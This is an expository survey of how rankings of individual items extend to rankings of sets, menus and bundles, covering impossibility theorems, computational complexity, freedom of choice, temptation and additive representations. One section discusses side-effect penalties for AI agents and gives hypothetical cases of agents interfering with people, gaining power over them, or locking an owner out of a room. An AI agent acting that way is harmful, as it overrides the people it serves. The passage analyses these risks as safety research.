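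The ranking by best and worst members is partial but not especially cautious. With ten items, it leaves 115,492 of the 522,753 pairs of sets unranked, or about 22 per cent, compared with about 72 per cent for Gärdenfors's rule. It puts {2, 3, 10} above {1, 8, 9}, even though a person prefers {1, 8, 9} if each item's utility equals its number and the items in a set are equally likely, since the average utilities are then 5 and 6. Maly notes that any transitive ranking of all the sets must include such comparisons if it satisfies dominance and independence.

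A designer can instead weaken independence. Pattanaik and Peleg studied *leximin*, which compares the worst members of two sets, then the next worst if those are the same, and so on. If the sets match until one runs out, the larger set ranks higher. Leximin is complete and satisfies dominance for any number of items. It satisfies independence when the added item is worse than everything in both sets, or when the two sets have no members in common, but can violate it otherwise. For example, leximin ranks {1, 2} above {1}, but adding 3 to both sets reverses the ranking, putting {1, 3} above {1, 2, 3}.

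Weakening dominance to simple dominance helps less. Simple dominance and ordinary independence are compatible for any number of items, but the lemma still holds for every transitive ranking that satisfies both, so a set's rank depends only on its best and worst members.

### Ranking only some of the sets

The two theorems assume that someone needs to rank every non-empty set, but a budget or quota often excludes many sets. Maly reports that with six items, if only the pair {1, 2} is excluded, a complete ranking of the other 62 sets can satisfy dominance and independence and agree with the item ranking on single items. The proof of the lemma uses {1, 2} to get from {1} to {1, 2, 3}, so it fails without that set.

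Removing a set can resolve the conflict only if the proof uses that set. Kannai and Peleg's proof never uses a set that contains both 1 and 6, so removing such a set leaves the contradiction in place. Which sets matter also depends on how the person ranks the items. With three items, dominance and strict independence become compatible if {3}, the set containing only the best item, is not available. But if someone else ranks that same object in the middle, the contradiction remains for her, because the three-item proof never uses the set containing only the middle item.

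Excluding enough sets can also make the conditions compatible by leaving no comparisons to which they apply. If every committee must have exactly three members, no committee is compared with the same committee plus one member, so every ranking satisfies both conditions, even one that puts the three worst candidates first.

Maly asks how hard it is for a computer to tell whether a given family of sets avoids the conflict. The difficulty depends on which item rankings the designer has to allow for. The table gives the results for dominance and strict independence when the designer has a full list of the sets on offer.

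| Question about the family of sets | Complete set ranking | Partial set ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Can one person's known item ranking be extended? | NP-complete | solvable in polynomial time |
| Can every possible item ranking be extended? | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Can at least one item ranking be extended? | NP-complete | NP-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows at a manageable rate as the list gets longer. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

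Suppose a city asks residents to rank individual projects and uses those ballots to derive their rankings of packages. The city must choose its method before the ballots come in, so the conditions it places on the derived rankings must be compatible for every ballot a resident might submit. If the derived rankings may be partial, finding a ballot that makes the conditions conflict may take a very long time, but anyone who finds one can prove the conflict quickly. If the rankings must be complete, even confirming that a particular ballot creates a conflict is hard in general.

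A system that serves one user at a time only needs to extend that user's ranking. If no item ranking can be extended to the sets on offer, the designer would want to know beforehand, so as to ask users for more information from the start.

Ordinary independence makes the problem easier only for partial rankings, where ranking sets by their best and worst members always works. For complete rankings, the first two questions in the table are as hard as before, and Maly leaves the third open.

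Designers usually have a description of the sets, such as "any package that costs less than two million and includes a project in each district", rather than a full list. Maly shows that the difficulty can rise exponentially when a logical circuit describes the family of sets.

These results concern the worst cases, and some families of sets are much easier to handle. Maly's dissertation (2020) considers families whose sets are connected pieces of a network, such as groups of neighbouring plots of land, and characterises which of these families avoid the conflict between dominance and strict independence. For families of this kind, a computer can quickly determine whether every item ranking can be extended.

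### Searching for conflicts by computer

Theorists have proposed many conditions besides dominance and independence. Geist and Endriss (2011), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, used a computer to search for conflicts among twenty conditions, including basic properties such as completeness and transitivity.

Their method relies on a proof that a conflict found with a few items persists with more. If a ranking of the sets that can be formed from seven items met the conditions, deleting one item and every set containing it would leave a ranking for six items that also met them. So if no ranking meets the conditions for six items, none does for seven. This reasoning works for any condition that doesn't require items or sets to exist beyond those it compares.

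For a fixed number of items, Geist and Endriss turned each condition into statements about true-or-false variables, such as whether {1, 4} is at least as good as {3}. A program called a SAT solver then checked whether all the statements could be true together. For the Kannai–Peleg theorem, there are about 1.5 × 10⁹⁷ complete rankings of the 63 sets, too many to check one by one. But the translation needed at most 4,005 variables, and the solver found the contradiction in about five seconds.

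A computer search then tested all combinations of the twenty conditions with up to eight items, almost 8.5 million cases. It skipped many of them, because adding conditions or items to an impossible case can't make it possible, and finished in about a day. It found 84 minimal impossibility theorems, meaning that dropping any one condition or using fewer items removes the conflict. Of these, 43 need only three or four items.

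The 84 theorems are not all separate discoveries, because some of the conditions imply others and so some of the theorems follow from others. Geist and Endriss ran an independent check on all the theorems except the five that need eight items.

One group of results adds a condition on the person's attitude to risk. Under *uncertainty aversion*, she always prefers a middle item for certain to a pair with one better and one worse item. Under *uncertainty appeal*, she always prefers the pair. Either attitude conflicts with dominance and independence when there are four or more items. The comparisons that ruled out neutrality show why, since aversion would put {3} above {2, 4}, and appeal would put {1, 3} above {2}.

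All but one of the 84 theorems involve some form of independence, and the exception is the obvious conflict between uncertainty aversion and uncertainty appeal. But six of the twenty conditions were versions of independence, so its frequency in the theorems is weak evidence that it usually causes the conflict. Giving up dominance does not guarantee consistency either, because strict independence, uncertainty aversion and *monotone consistency* cannot all hold when there are five or more items. Monotone consistency requires that if A is at least as good as B, then A and B combined are at least as good as B.

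### A characterisation that no ranking satisfied

The search also revealed the full extent of an error in *Choice under complete uncertainty* (Pattanaik, Xu and Bossert, 2000). The paper claimed that the worst-then-best rule is the only complete ranking that satisfies simple dominance, independence, uncertainty aversion and *top monotonicity*. Top monotonicity means that if x is better than y and y is better than z, then {x, z} is better than {y, z}. The paper made a parallel claim about best-then-worst.

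In *A note on Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu's "Choice under complete uncertainty"*, Arlegi (2003) gave a counterexample showing that neither rule satisfies all the conditions. The condition they violate is independence. The earlier example with {b, d} and {c} showed this for best-then-worst, and its mirror image shows it for worst-then-best. According to Maly, the mistaken claim still appears in the 2004 version of the survey by Barberà and colleagues.

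Arlegi's note left open whether some other ranking might satisfy the four conditions. Geist and Endriss found that with four or more items none does, even if it leaves some pairs unranked, so long as it is transitive. Once the computer had told them where to look, they could write out a short proof by hand:

- By uncertainty aversion, {3} is better than {2, 4}. Add 1 to both, and by independence {1, 3} is at least as good as {1, 2, 4}.
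- By simple dominance, {1, 2} is better than {1}. Add 4 to both, and by independence {1, 2, 4} is at least as good as {1, 4}.
- By top monotonicity, {1, 4} is better than {1, 3}. So {1, 2, 4} is better than {1, 3}, which contradicts the first step.

With four or more items, no ranking meets all four conditions. Half of the original theorem, that any ranking meeting them must be worst-then-best, was therefore trivially true.

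Arlegi also gave a correct characterisation of the worst-then-best rule. It keeps uncertainty aversion and top monotonicity, drops independence, and adds monotone consistency and two other conditions. Geist and Endriss tested how much independence could be restored. They found that with four or more items, uncertainty aversion, top monotonicity and monotone consistency together conflict with even a weak form of independence that applies only when the added item is worse than everything in both sets.

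## Ranking menus from which one will choose

The simplest rule for ranking menus is the indirect-utility criterion, which compares them by their best items. It orders sets exactly as maximax does, but it doesn't depend on optimism, because a diner chooses her own dish from the menu.

Ranking menus by their best items leaves exactly a third of all pairs of menus tied, however many items there are. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gave a way to test whether a person ranks menus by this rule without knowing how they rank the items. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, then adding all of B's items to A must leave it equally good. A complete and transitive ranking of menus passes this test if and only if it matches a comparison of their best items under some ranking of the items.

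The rule is right if the diner knows what she will want when she orders, every dish will still be available, and she cares only about what she ends up eating.

### Not knowing what one will want

Suppose a diner books a restaurant on Monday for Friday and expects to be in one of two moods, each equally likely. In a light mood, fish is worth 10 to her and steak 2. In a hungry mood, fish is worth 4 and steak 8. A restaurant that serves only fish is worth 7 to her on average, and one that serves only steak is worth 5. A restaurant that serves both is worth 9, because she will eat fish in the light mood and steak in the hungry one. The best-member rule ranks the fish restaurant and the one that serves both equally, even though she prefers the one that serves both.

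Kreps's formula generalises this calculation. If p(s) is the probability of mood s and u(x, s) is the value of dish x in that mood, the value of menu A is

V(A) = Σₛ p(s) × max u(x, s), where the maximum is over the dishes x in A.

He proved that, with finitely many items, a complete and transitive ranking of menus fits this formula for some set of moods if and only if it meets two conditions. First, a menu must rank at least as high as any part of it. Second, if adding the items in B to A makes no difference, adding them must still make no difference after A has gained other items. Barberà and colleagues point out that the second condition always holds when no two menus tie. Any ranking without ties therefore fits the formula if it never puts a menu below a part of itself.

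The formula rules out so little that a ranking of menus can't show what the diner believes about her future mood. Suppose she gives the light mood only one chance in five, but values fish at 25 and steak at 5 in that mood, and fish at 2.5 and steak at 5 in the hungry mood. The three restaurants are still worth 7, 5 and 9. Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that a preference for larger menus also fits an extreme pessimist, who values each menu by its best item in whichever mood is worst for that menu. If fish is worth 7 and steak 9 in one mood, and fish 9 and steak 5 in the other, the pessimist also values the three restaurants at 7, 5 and 9.

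Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, narrowed the possibilities by having the person also compare menus of lotteries. If the person's ranking meets their conditions, essentially only one set of possible future tastes fits it. The probabilities of those tastes remain arbitrary, since doubling every value under one taste and halving its probability leaves the ranking unchanged.

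A designer who doesn't want to assume probabilities can use a partial ranking. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) starts from a list of the item rankings a person might come to hold, and counts menu A as at least as good as menu B only if A's best item is at least as good as B's under every ranking on the list. If the list contains a single ranking, this is the indirect-utility criterion. If it contains every possible ranking, A is at least as good as B only when A includes everything in B.

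### Items that may run out

Someone who knows exactly what she wants may still prefer a longer menu, because a dish can sell out. Suppose she values fish at 10 and steak at 6, and restaurants always have steak but run out of fish half the time. A restaurant that serves only fish is worth 5 to her, one that serves only steak is worth 6, and one that serves both is worth 8. She would rather book at the steak restaurant than the fish restaurant, even though she prefers fish when both are available. The best-member rule gets this comparison wrong even though each menu has only one dish.

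Barberà and Grodal studied uncertainty about which dishes will run out. If dishes can run out in any combination, with any probabilities, then every tie-free ranking that puts each menu above all the smaller menus it contains is possible. If each dish runs out independently of the others, some of these rankings are impossible. For example, adding the diner's favourite dish to two menus can't reverse their order, because she eats it whenever it is available, and when it runs out the menus compare as they did before.

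Barberà and colleagues give a ranking that breaks this rule. From best to worst, it lists the pairs {y, z}, {x, z}, {x, y}, then the single dishes x, y, z. Adding any one dish to each of the other two reverses their order, so none of the three can be the favourite.

### Valuing choice itself

Foster describes a graduate, Jill, whose favourite career is civil engineering. By the best-member rule, being allowed to become an engineer and nothing else is as good for her as choosing engineering from a wide range of careers. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, observes that standard consumer theory likewise counts a shopper as no worse off if everything except the bundle she would have bought disappears from the shops. Sen separates the question of whether she has less freedom from whether the loss matters to her well-being. She can have less freedom even if she would have bought the same things.

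Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed three conditions in 1990 for ranking menus by the freedom they offer:

- All menus with one item are equal, since none of them offers a choice.
- A menu with two items is better than a menu with only one of them.
- Adding the same new item to two menus, or removing an item that both contain, never changes how they compare.

The only transitive ranking that meets all three conditions ranks menus by their number of items. For example, {a, b} and {c, d} must tie. The first condition makes {a} tie with {c}, and adding b to both shows that {a, b} ties with {b, c}. Likewise, {b} ties with {d}, and adding c to both shows that {b, c} ties with {c, d}. By transitivity, {a, b} then ties with {c, d}. The second and third conditions then put larger menus above smaller ones. Counting avoids the conflict between strict independence and dominance by satisfying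 the first and violating the second, since adding a bad item improves a menu as much as adding a good one.

Foster relaxes the conditions to find out which contributes most to the result. If the conditions require only that a second item not make a menu worse, the only additional possible ranking is one in which all menus are equal. If, in addition, the third condition covers only adding items, not removing them, menus may also be ranked by their number of items up to some limit. With a limit of three, a menu of thirty dishes offers no more freedom than a menu of three. Quality still plays no part, so Foster identifies the first condition as the main source of the result.

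Amartya Sen rejects that condition. In an example that Barberà and colleagues quote, he wants to go home from the office and could either walk normally or hop on one leg. He finds it absurd to say that he has as much effective freedom when permitted only to hop as when permitted only to walk. The same example undermines the second condition, because permission to hop adds little to the freedom of someone who can already walk. Counting also treats near-duplicates as separate options, so by that measure ten brands of the same tea offer as much choice as ten different drinks.

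Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had earlier tried to count only options that matter. In their account, an item adds freedom if some reasonable person in the chooser's position would prefer it to everything else on the menu, and otherwise adds none. This conflicts with the idea that all one-item menus are equal. Any reasonable person would rather walk than hop, so {walk, hop} is better than {hop}. Since no reasonable person would choose to hop, {walk, hop} is also equal to {walk}. {walk} must therefore be better than {hop}, although both menus have one item.

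Which assumption to drop depends on why choice matters. If it matters because it gives people better outcomes, {walk} is better than {hop} and the first condition should be dropped. If it matters because making difficult choices develops judgement, as John Stuart Mill argued, adding an obviously superior option may not help, and Sugden notes that it can even remove the need to think.

### Combining the best item with the number of items

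A person may care about both her final pick and having a choice. Walter Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu studied two rules that combine these concerns. The best-first rule ranks menus by their best items and breaks ties by the number of items. The number-first rule ranks menus by the number of items and breaks ties by their best items.

Let the item ranking be a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d. Both rules rank {a, d} above {a}, because the menus have the same best item and {a, d} has more items. They disagree about {a} and {b, c}. The best-first rule ranks {a} higher because a is better than b, while the number-first rule ranks {b, c} higher because it has more items. Both rules are extreme. Under the best-first rule, no number of good alternatives makes up for a slightly worse best item. The number-first rule ranks {c, d} above {a} however bad c and d are.

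Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen allow a trade-off between the quality of a menu's best item and the menu's length. Their rule counts the available items that are no better than the menu's best item, counts the items on the menu, and adds the two counts with chosen weights. With equal weights and only these four items available, {a} scores 4 + 1 and {b, c} scores 3 + 2, so they tie. If a fifth item that is worse than a but better than b becomes available, the score of {a} rises to 6 and that of {b, c} stays at 5, although neither menu contains the new item. The rule uses the first count as a stand-in for the best item's quality, which an item ranking doesn't measure.

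A more cautious rule ranks one menu at least as high as another only if the first has at least as many items and its best item is at least as good. It doesn't rank {a} against {b, c}, because {a} has the better best item but fewer items.

### When a shorter menu is better

Under the rules so far, adding an item never makes a menu worse. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider someone who decides in the morning where to have lunch. She wants to eat a vegetarian dish but knows that at lunchtime she will crave a hamburger. She may prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers, even if she would resist the temptation at one that does.

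In their model, each dish x has a value u(x), which is how good it is when she has no alternative, and a pull v(x), which is how tempting it is. A menu is worth

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y), where both maxima are over the dishes in A.

She picks the dish with the highest sum of value and pull. The cost of self-control is the strongest pull on the menu minus the pull of the dish she picks.

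Suppose the vegetarian dish has value 6 and pull 1, and the hamburger has value 2 and pull 3. The vegetarian restaurant is worth 7 − 1 = 6, and the hamburger bar is worth 5 − 3 = 2. At a restaurant with both, she eats the vegetarian dish, but resisting the hamburger reduces the menu's value by 2, to 7 − 3 = 4. If the hamburger's pull rises to 6, she eats the hamburger, and the menu with both is worth 2, the same as the hamburger bar.

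The order 6, 4, 2 puts the pair between the two single dishes. An expected-utility maximiser ranks them the same way when someone else draws lots to pick the dish, so this ranking can come either from a person who has no control over the outcome or from one who chooses but has to resist temptation.

Besides standard conditions from expected-utility theory, the model requires *set betweenness*: if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the two combined are no better than A and no worse than B. This excludes the diner with uncertain moods, who values fish and steak together above either alone. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that it also excludes some kinds of temptation. If temptations add up, a menu with both crisps and chocolate could be worse than a menu with only one of them. In a later paper, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argued that some of the excluded cases may matter in applications,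 and proposed weaker conditions.

Whether the shorter menu is better for her depends on whose judgement counts. In an older account by Robert Strotz, her preferences change between morning and lunchtime, so removing the hamburger helps the morning self but makes the lunchtime self worse off. Gul and Pesendorfer assume that her preferences over menus and meals together stay the same, which makes removing the temptation a clear gain. When she always gives in, the two accounts predict the same behaviour, so watching her can't settle which is right.

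### Artificial agents that keep options open

Researchers have used related rules to discourage artificial agents from causing damage that their instructions don't mention. If a robot's reward depends only on how quickly it crosses a room, it may knock over a vase on the way. A designer can't list everything the robot should leave alone, but can subtract a penalty from its reward when the robot makes some states of the world harder to reach.

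*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) defines a state's reachability by how soon the agent could get there if it tried. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state the agent is certain to reach in two steps has a reachability of 0.81. As the discount factor approaches 1, delay stops mattering, and reachability becomes the highest probability the agent could have of ever getting there. The penalty compares each state's reachability after the agent's action with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing at that step. It is the average loss in reachability, with any gains ignored.

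If delay doesn't matter and nothing happens by chance, every state is either reachable or not. The penalty then ranks actions by how many of the states reachable under inaction remain reachable. This is Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule, applied to the options the agent started with, and Sen's objection applies to it too. Suppose a vase can be intact or broken and a sheet of paper smooth or creased, giving four states. Breaking the vase makes two of them permanently unreachable, and so does creasing the paper. The penalties are equal, although the owner cares only about the vase.

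A more general version gives partial credit for reaching something similar to the target state. If a creased sheet counts as nearly the same as a smooth one, the penalty for creasing it is small. This also deals with near-duplicates, but someone has to supply the measure of similarity, and making one that reflects what the owner cares about takes much of the work the penalty was supposed to avoid.

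The counting version is also a special case of Kreps's formula, in which each state of the world corresponds to one possible future taste, all tastes are equally likely, and a person with a given taste values only the corresponding state. The expected value of a menu is then proportional to the number of states on it. Counting suits a designer who has no idea what people will want later, but most designers know that people are more likely to want the vase intact than broken.

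In 2019 Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which uses a set of auxiliary goals instead of states. For each goal, it compares the total reward the agent could achieve over time after an action with the total it could achieve after doing nothing. The goals correspond to Kreps's moods, and each total is an indirect utility because it assumes that the agent will make the best choices for that goal.

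However, this penalty counts gains as well as losses. Suppose an agent that does nothing could score 5 on each of two goals. An action that changes these attainable scores to 5 and 3 gets the same penalty as one that changes them to 5 and 7, while Kreps's formula would rank the second action higher. The designer may want to discourage both, because an agent that becomes much better at achieving many different goals may be gaining power over people. As with temptation, a larger menu can be worse, but here the reason is that the designer distrusts the agent choosing from it.

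Both penalties can discourage changes that the designer wants, such as baking a loaf, which uses up flour. A large enough penalty would leave the agent doing nothing. If the designer compares each state with the world at the start, the agent incurs a penalty when someone eats the last apple, which gives it an incentive to stop her. Comparing each state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removes that incentive, because she would have eaten the apple anyway.

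Even with a good comparison point, the penalties measure what the agent can bring about, while the designer usually wants to protect what people can choose. A robot that locks a door and keeps the key can still reach every state it could before, perhaps after a short delay, but the owner can no longer use the room.

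## Ranking bundles received together

When an executor divides an estate, each heir keeps everything in her share, so neither luck nor a later choice decides what she ends up with. Suppose one heir ranks four items z ≻ y ≻ x ≻ w and would be glad to have any of them. These items can form sixteen shares, including the empty one, but her ranking compares only the four that contain a single item.

### Counting from the top

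If the heir always prefers having more and her preferences are responsive, the executor can compare most of the shares. The comparisons that follow from these two assumptions form a partial order called the *responsive set extension*.

The matching rule finds these comparisons by counting. For each share, the executor counts how many of her top one, top two, top three and top four things it contains. The share {z, w} has the counts 1, 1, 1, 2, and {y, x} has 0, 1, 2, 2. Written as four digits, the counts are:

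- Nothing: 0000
- One thing: {w} 0001, {x} 0011, {y} 0111, {z} 1111
- Two things: {x, w} 0012, {y, w} 0112, {y, x} 0122, {z, w} 1112, {z, x} 1122, {z, y} 1222
- Three things: {y, x, w} 0123, {z, x, w} 1123, {z, y, w} 1223, {z, y, x} 1233
- Everything: 1234

One share is better than another if none of its digits is lower and at least one is higher. The sixteen shares form 120 pairs, and this test ranks 110 of them. The other ten stay open. Six of the ten have no item in common:

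- {y} against {x, w}
- {z} against {x, w}
- {z} against {y, w}
- {z} against {y, x}
- {z} against {y, x, w}
- {z, w} against {y, x}

Each of the remaining four is one of these comparisons with an item added to both sides. For example, adding w to both sides of {z} against {y, x} gives {z, w} against {y, x, w}.

To see why counting works, suppose that each thing has a value to the heir and that a share is worth the sum of its parts. If u(z) is the value of z, and so on, and c₁ to c₄ are a share's four counts, its total value is

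c₁[u(z) − u(y)] + c₂[u(y) − u(x)] + c₃[u(x) − u(w)] + c₄u(w).

Every bracket is positive, and so is u(w), so a share with higher counts is worth more whatever the values are. If each share is higher on some count, either can be worth more, depending on which gaps are large. When {z, w} is compared with {y, x}, everything cancels except the gap between z and y and the gap between x and w. The heir should prefer {z, w} if the first gap is larger, but her ranking doesn't show whether it is.

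Some decisions don't require comparing bundles that the ranking of single items leaves unranked. If the heir may take any two things, {z, y} ranks above every other pair, so no one needs to know how much the heir prefers one thing to another. The executor does need to know this when he has to offer ready-made shares, or when the things differ in cost and a budget limits the total.

### Filling the gaps with scores

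A common way to settle the open pairs is to score each item and add up the scores. The table shows the results for the six basic pairs under four sets of scores, all of which agree with the heir's ranking of single things. The last column shows a *lexicographic* rule, under which the preferred share is the one with the best item that the two shares don't have in common.

| Open pair | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 10, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 3.9, 3.8, 1 | Lexicographic |
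|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {y} and {x, w} | tie | {y} | tie | {x, w} | {y} |
| {z} and {x, w} | {z} | {z} | {z} | {x, w} | {z} |
| {z} and {y, w} | tie | {z} | {z} | {y, w} | {z} |
| {z} and {y, x} | {y, x} | tie | {z} | {y, x} | {z} |
| {z} and {y, x, w} | {y, x, w} | tie | {z} | {y, x, w} | {z} |
| {z, w} and {y, x} | tie | tie | {z, w} | {y, x} | {z, w} |

The first two columns are versions of Borda scoring, where neighbouring items differ by one point. They rank shares of equal size the same way, because switching versions changes both totals equally. But they compare {z} and {y, x, w} differently, because lowering every score by one takes three points from the larger share and only one from the smaller. When the lowest score is zero, w also adds nothing to a share's total, although the heir would be glad to have it.

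In *Proportional Borda allocations*, Darmann and Klamler use the version in which the lowest-ranked item scores zero. They study how to divide items so that everyone gets a proportional share. For two people, this means that each gets at least half of the total value, as that person values the items. They show that, under certain assumptions, letting people pick items in a suitable order achieves this. They consider Borda scores reasonable when only a ranking is available.

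A share can be proportional by Borda scores but far from proportional by the person's actual values. Suppose two heirs rank four items the same way, and one gets the first and last choices, {z, w}, while the other gets the middle two, {y, x}. With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each heir has half of the six points. But if the items are actually worth 10, 3, 2 and 1 to both heirs, the second heir gets 5 out of a total value of 16, less than a third.

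Equal steps between scores can be justified if we treat the unknown values as independent random draws, with every value between zero and some maximum equally likely. The best of four things is then worth four-fifths of the maximum on average, the next three-fifths, and so on, which gives scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. But these scores depend on the distribution. If small values are common and large ones rare, as in an exponential distribution, the averages are in the proportions 25, 13, 7 and 3. The share {z, w} then beats {y, x} by 28 to 20, whereas Borda scores give a tie. An executor who knows what estates usually contain could choose between these distributions, but he couldn't do so from the heir's ranking alone.

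The lexicographic rule is much stronger. It puts {z} above {y, x, w}, so the heir would give up everything else to keep her favourite. The rule is equivalent to adding up scores such as 8, 4, 2 and 1, where each item outweighs all the lower ones together. This suits someone ranking a house, a car, a bicycle and a bicycle bell, but it would probably misrepresent the heir's preferences over four paintings of similar quality.

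### Why neutrality rules out trade-offs

A theorem shows that two mild-looking conditions lead to lexicographic rules, even though such rules look extreme. Bossert (1995), in *Preference Extension Rules for Ranking Sets of Alternatives with a Fixed Cardinality*, studied rankings of sets of the same size. A college with a fixed number of places faces this problem when it compares possible classes of students.

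The two conditions are responsiveness and a version of neutrality, under which a comparison between two classes may depend only on which members of one rank above which members of the other. Suppose the college has q places and at least 2q + 1 applicants. As Barberà and colleagues state the result, a complete and transitive ranking of classes meets both conditions only if it is lexicographic by rank. The college first compares the two classes at one chosen position, say the third-best student. If the same student fills that position in both classes, the college compares them at a second position, and so on in a fixed sequence.

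The proof is short when there are two places and five students, numbered from 1 for the worst to 5 for the best. When {5, 1} is compared with {4, 2} or {4, 3}, it contains the best and worst of the four students, and the other pair contains the two in between. Neutrality therefore requires the same result in both comparisons. The result can't be a tie, because {5, 1} would then tie with both {4, 2} and {4, 3}, and responsiveness makes {4, 3} better than {4, 2}. So either the outer pair always wins or the inner pair always does. Responsiveness settles all other comparisons of pairs, which leaves exactly two rules, one that compares the best students first and one that compares the worst students first. With three places, the positions can be compared in six different orders, so there are six rules.

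An admissions officer filling two places from a hundred applicants would like neither rule for pairs. Comparing the best students first puts the 1st and 100th applicants ahead of the 2nd and 3rd. Comparing the worst first puts the 98th and 99th ahead of the 1st and 100th. Weighing a gain at one position against a loss at the other can't produce a compromise, because knowing which pair is better at each position doesn't show how large the gain or loss is.

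Borda scoring also uses only the ranking, but it violates neutrality. With scores of 5 to 1, the pair {5, 1} ties with {4, 2} but loses to {4, 3}, because Borda scoring takes account of how many places apart two students are, which neutrality forbids. Bossert's theorem therefore allows a rule based on a ranking to be non-lexicographic, but the rule can allow trade-offs only if it treats some comparisons with the same pattern differently. Anyone who uses such a rule needs a reason to believe that places in the ranking, or something else about the students, indicate how much better one is than another.

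An incomplete ranking can meet both conditions for any number of applicants. The counting test does so by leaving every outer pair unranked against every inner pair. With four applicants and two places, Borda scores also meet both conditions, even though they rank every pair. The only comparison between an outer and an inner pair is then {4, 1} against {3, 2}, and Borda scores tie them without contradiction.

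### Items a person would rather not have

If the heir doesn't want everything, the executor also has to know whether something she wants makes up for something she doesn't. Fishburn's signed orderings can supply this information. Suppose the manager from the hiring example ranks three candidates as follows, where x* means leaving candidate x out:

p ≻ r* ≻ q ≻ q* ≻ r ≻ p*.

She ranks hiring p above leaving p out, and likewise for q, so she wants both. She doesn't want r. The lower half of her ranking mirrors the upper half, as Fishburn requires. If she ranks hiring p above leaving r out, she must also rank hiring r above leaving p out.

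The signed ordering adds comparisons between hiring one person and keeping another out. Hiring p ranks above keeping r out, so the committee {p, r} is better than nobody. Keeping r out ranks above hiring q, so {q, r} is worse than nobody. A ranking that only placed "nobody" between q and r would not settle either case. If a committee's value were the sum of its members' values, the signed ordering would show which values are positive and rank all the values by absolute size.

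For larger committees, Fishburn tries to pair each unwanted member with a different wanted one whose hiring matters at least as much as keeping the unwanted one out. The committee is desirable if every unwanted member can be paired this way and either hiring matters more in at least one pair or a wanted member is left over. The same test with the roles of wanted and unwanted members swapped identifies undesirable committees. In the partial order that Barberà and colleagues describe, every desirable committee ranks above every undesirable one.

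The tests still leave gaps. Suppose a fourth candidate, s, is a milder nuisance than r. Hiring p matters more than keeping out either of them, but p can be paired with only one, so the committee {p, r, s} is neither desirable nor undesirable. The tests also don't rank two desirable committees against each other, such as {p, r} and {q}. In both cases the answer depends on how much more p matters than the others, which a signed ordering doesn't record.

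### When a ranking of bundles is a sum

The scores so far were guesses about rankings that nobody had stated. Now suppose the heir ranks all sixteen shares. Her ranking has an *additive representation* if the four things can be given scores such that one share ranks above another exactly when the scores of the things in it have a higher total.

Separability is much weaker than this. It requires only that an item worth having alone is worth adding to any set, and that an item not worth having alone never is. Barberà and colleagues give a ranking of three items that is separable but not additive. From best to worst, it is

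{x, y, z}, {x, y}, {x, z}, {y, z}, {z}, {y}, {x}, ∅.

Every item is worth having, and adding one always improves the set, so the ranking is separable. But {z} ranks above {y}, which requires z to have the higher score, and {x, y} ranks above {x, z}, which requires y to have the higher score. No scores can meet both requirements. The ranking isn't responsive either, because replacing y with the better item z makes {x, y} worse.

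Separability is enough for some purposes. Suppose a club holds a separate majority vote on each applicant, and each member votes for the applicants she wants. Her vote on an applicant matters only if the other members are evenly split. In that case, admitting someone she wants improves the new intake whoever else gets in, so she can't gain by voting against her own wishes. Barberà, Hugo Sonnenschein and Lin Zhou used separability to characterise a class of voting schemes that are safe from manipulation. Adding up scores would also let the club decide whether one strong applicant is better than two weaker ones, but it doesn't need to decide that when it votes on each applicant separately.

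Strict independence requires that a set strictly preferred to another remain so when an item in neither set is added to both. It implies responsiveness and is closer to additivity than responsiveness is. Every ranking by total score satisfies it.

But responsiveness doesn't imply strict independence. The heir may rank {z} above {y, x} but {y, x, w} above {z, w}, and neither comparison conflicts with the counts. Seventy-eight complete rankings of the sixteen shares, without ties, respect all 110 settled comparisons, but only 14 of them satisfy strict independence. Christian, Conder and Slinko list these 14 in *Flippable Pairs and Subset Comparisons in Comparative Probability Orderings*, and each is a ranking by total score.

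Strict independence excludes 64 of the 78 rankings of four items' bundles that responsiveness allows. Only 14 remain because the six basic questions constrain one another. If {z} beats {y, x}, for example, then {z, w} must beat {y, x} too. With four items, anyone who accepts strict independence can represent the heir's ranking of shares by assigning each item a value and adding the values in each share.

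### Five items and four inequalities

In 1931 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti asked whether strict independence always guarantees an additive representation. He was interested in probability, where the items are possible states of the world, a set of them is an event, a set ranking orders events by likelihood, and the scores are probabilities. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed that the guarantee holds for up to four items. With five, a ranking can satisfy strict independence and still have no additive representation.

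Christian and Slinko (2005), in *Answers to Two Questions of Fishburn on Subset Comparisons*, write out one of their examples with the items numbered from worst to best. If 13 stands for {1, 3}, the lower half of the ranking runs upwards as follows:

∅, 1, 2, 3, 12, 13, 4, 14, 23, 5, 123, 24, 34, 15, 124, 25.

The next set is 134. The upper half of the ranking mirrors the lower half. One set ranks below another exactly when the items it leaves out, taken together, rank above the items the other leaves out.

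Scores of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10 come very close to fitting. They never put two sets in the wrong order, but they give equal totals to four pairs that have no items in common, and to the pairs formed by adding items to both sides of these. The ranking breaks the four ties, and an additive representation would need scores U that satisfy all four inequalities:

- U(4) > U(1) + U(3)
- U(2) + U(3) > U(1) + U(4)
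- U(1) + U(5) > U(3) + U(4)
- U(1) + U(3) + U(4) > U(2) + U(5)

Adding these inequalities gives 2U(1) + U(2) + 2U(3) + 2U(4) + U(5) on both sides. A number would have to be greater than itself, so no such scores exist.

The conflict is easier to see if we add the inequalities two at a time. The first two together imply that item 2 is worth more than two copies of item 1, and the last two imply the reverse. The person never contradicts herself openly, because there is only one of each item and nobody asks her about two copies.

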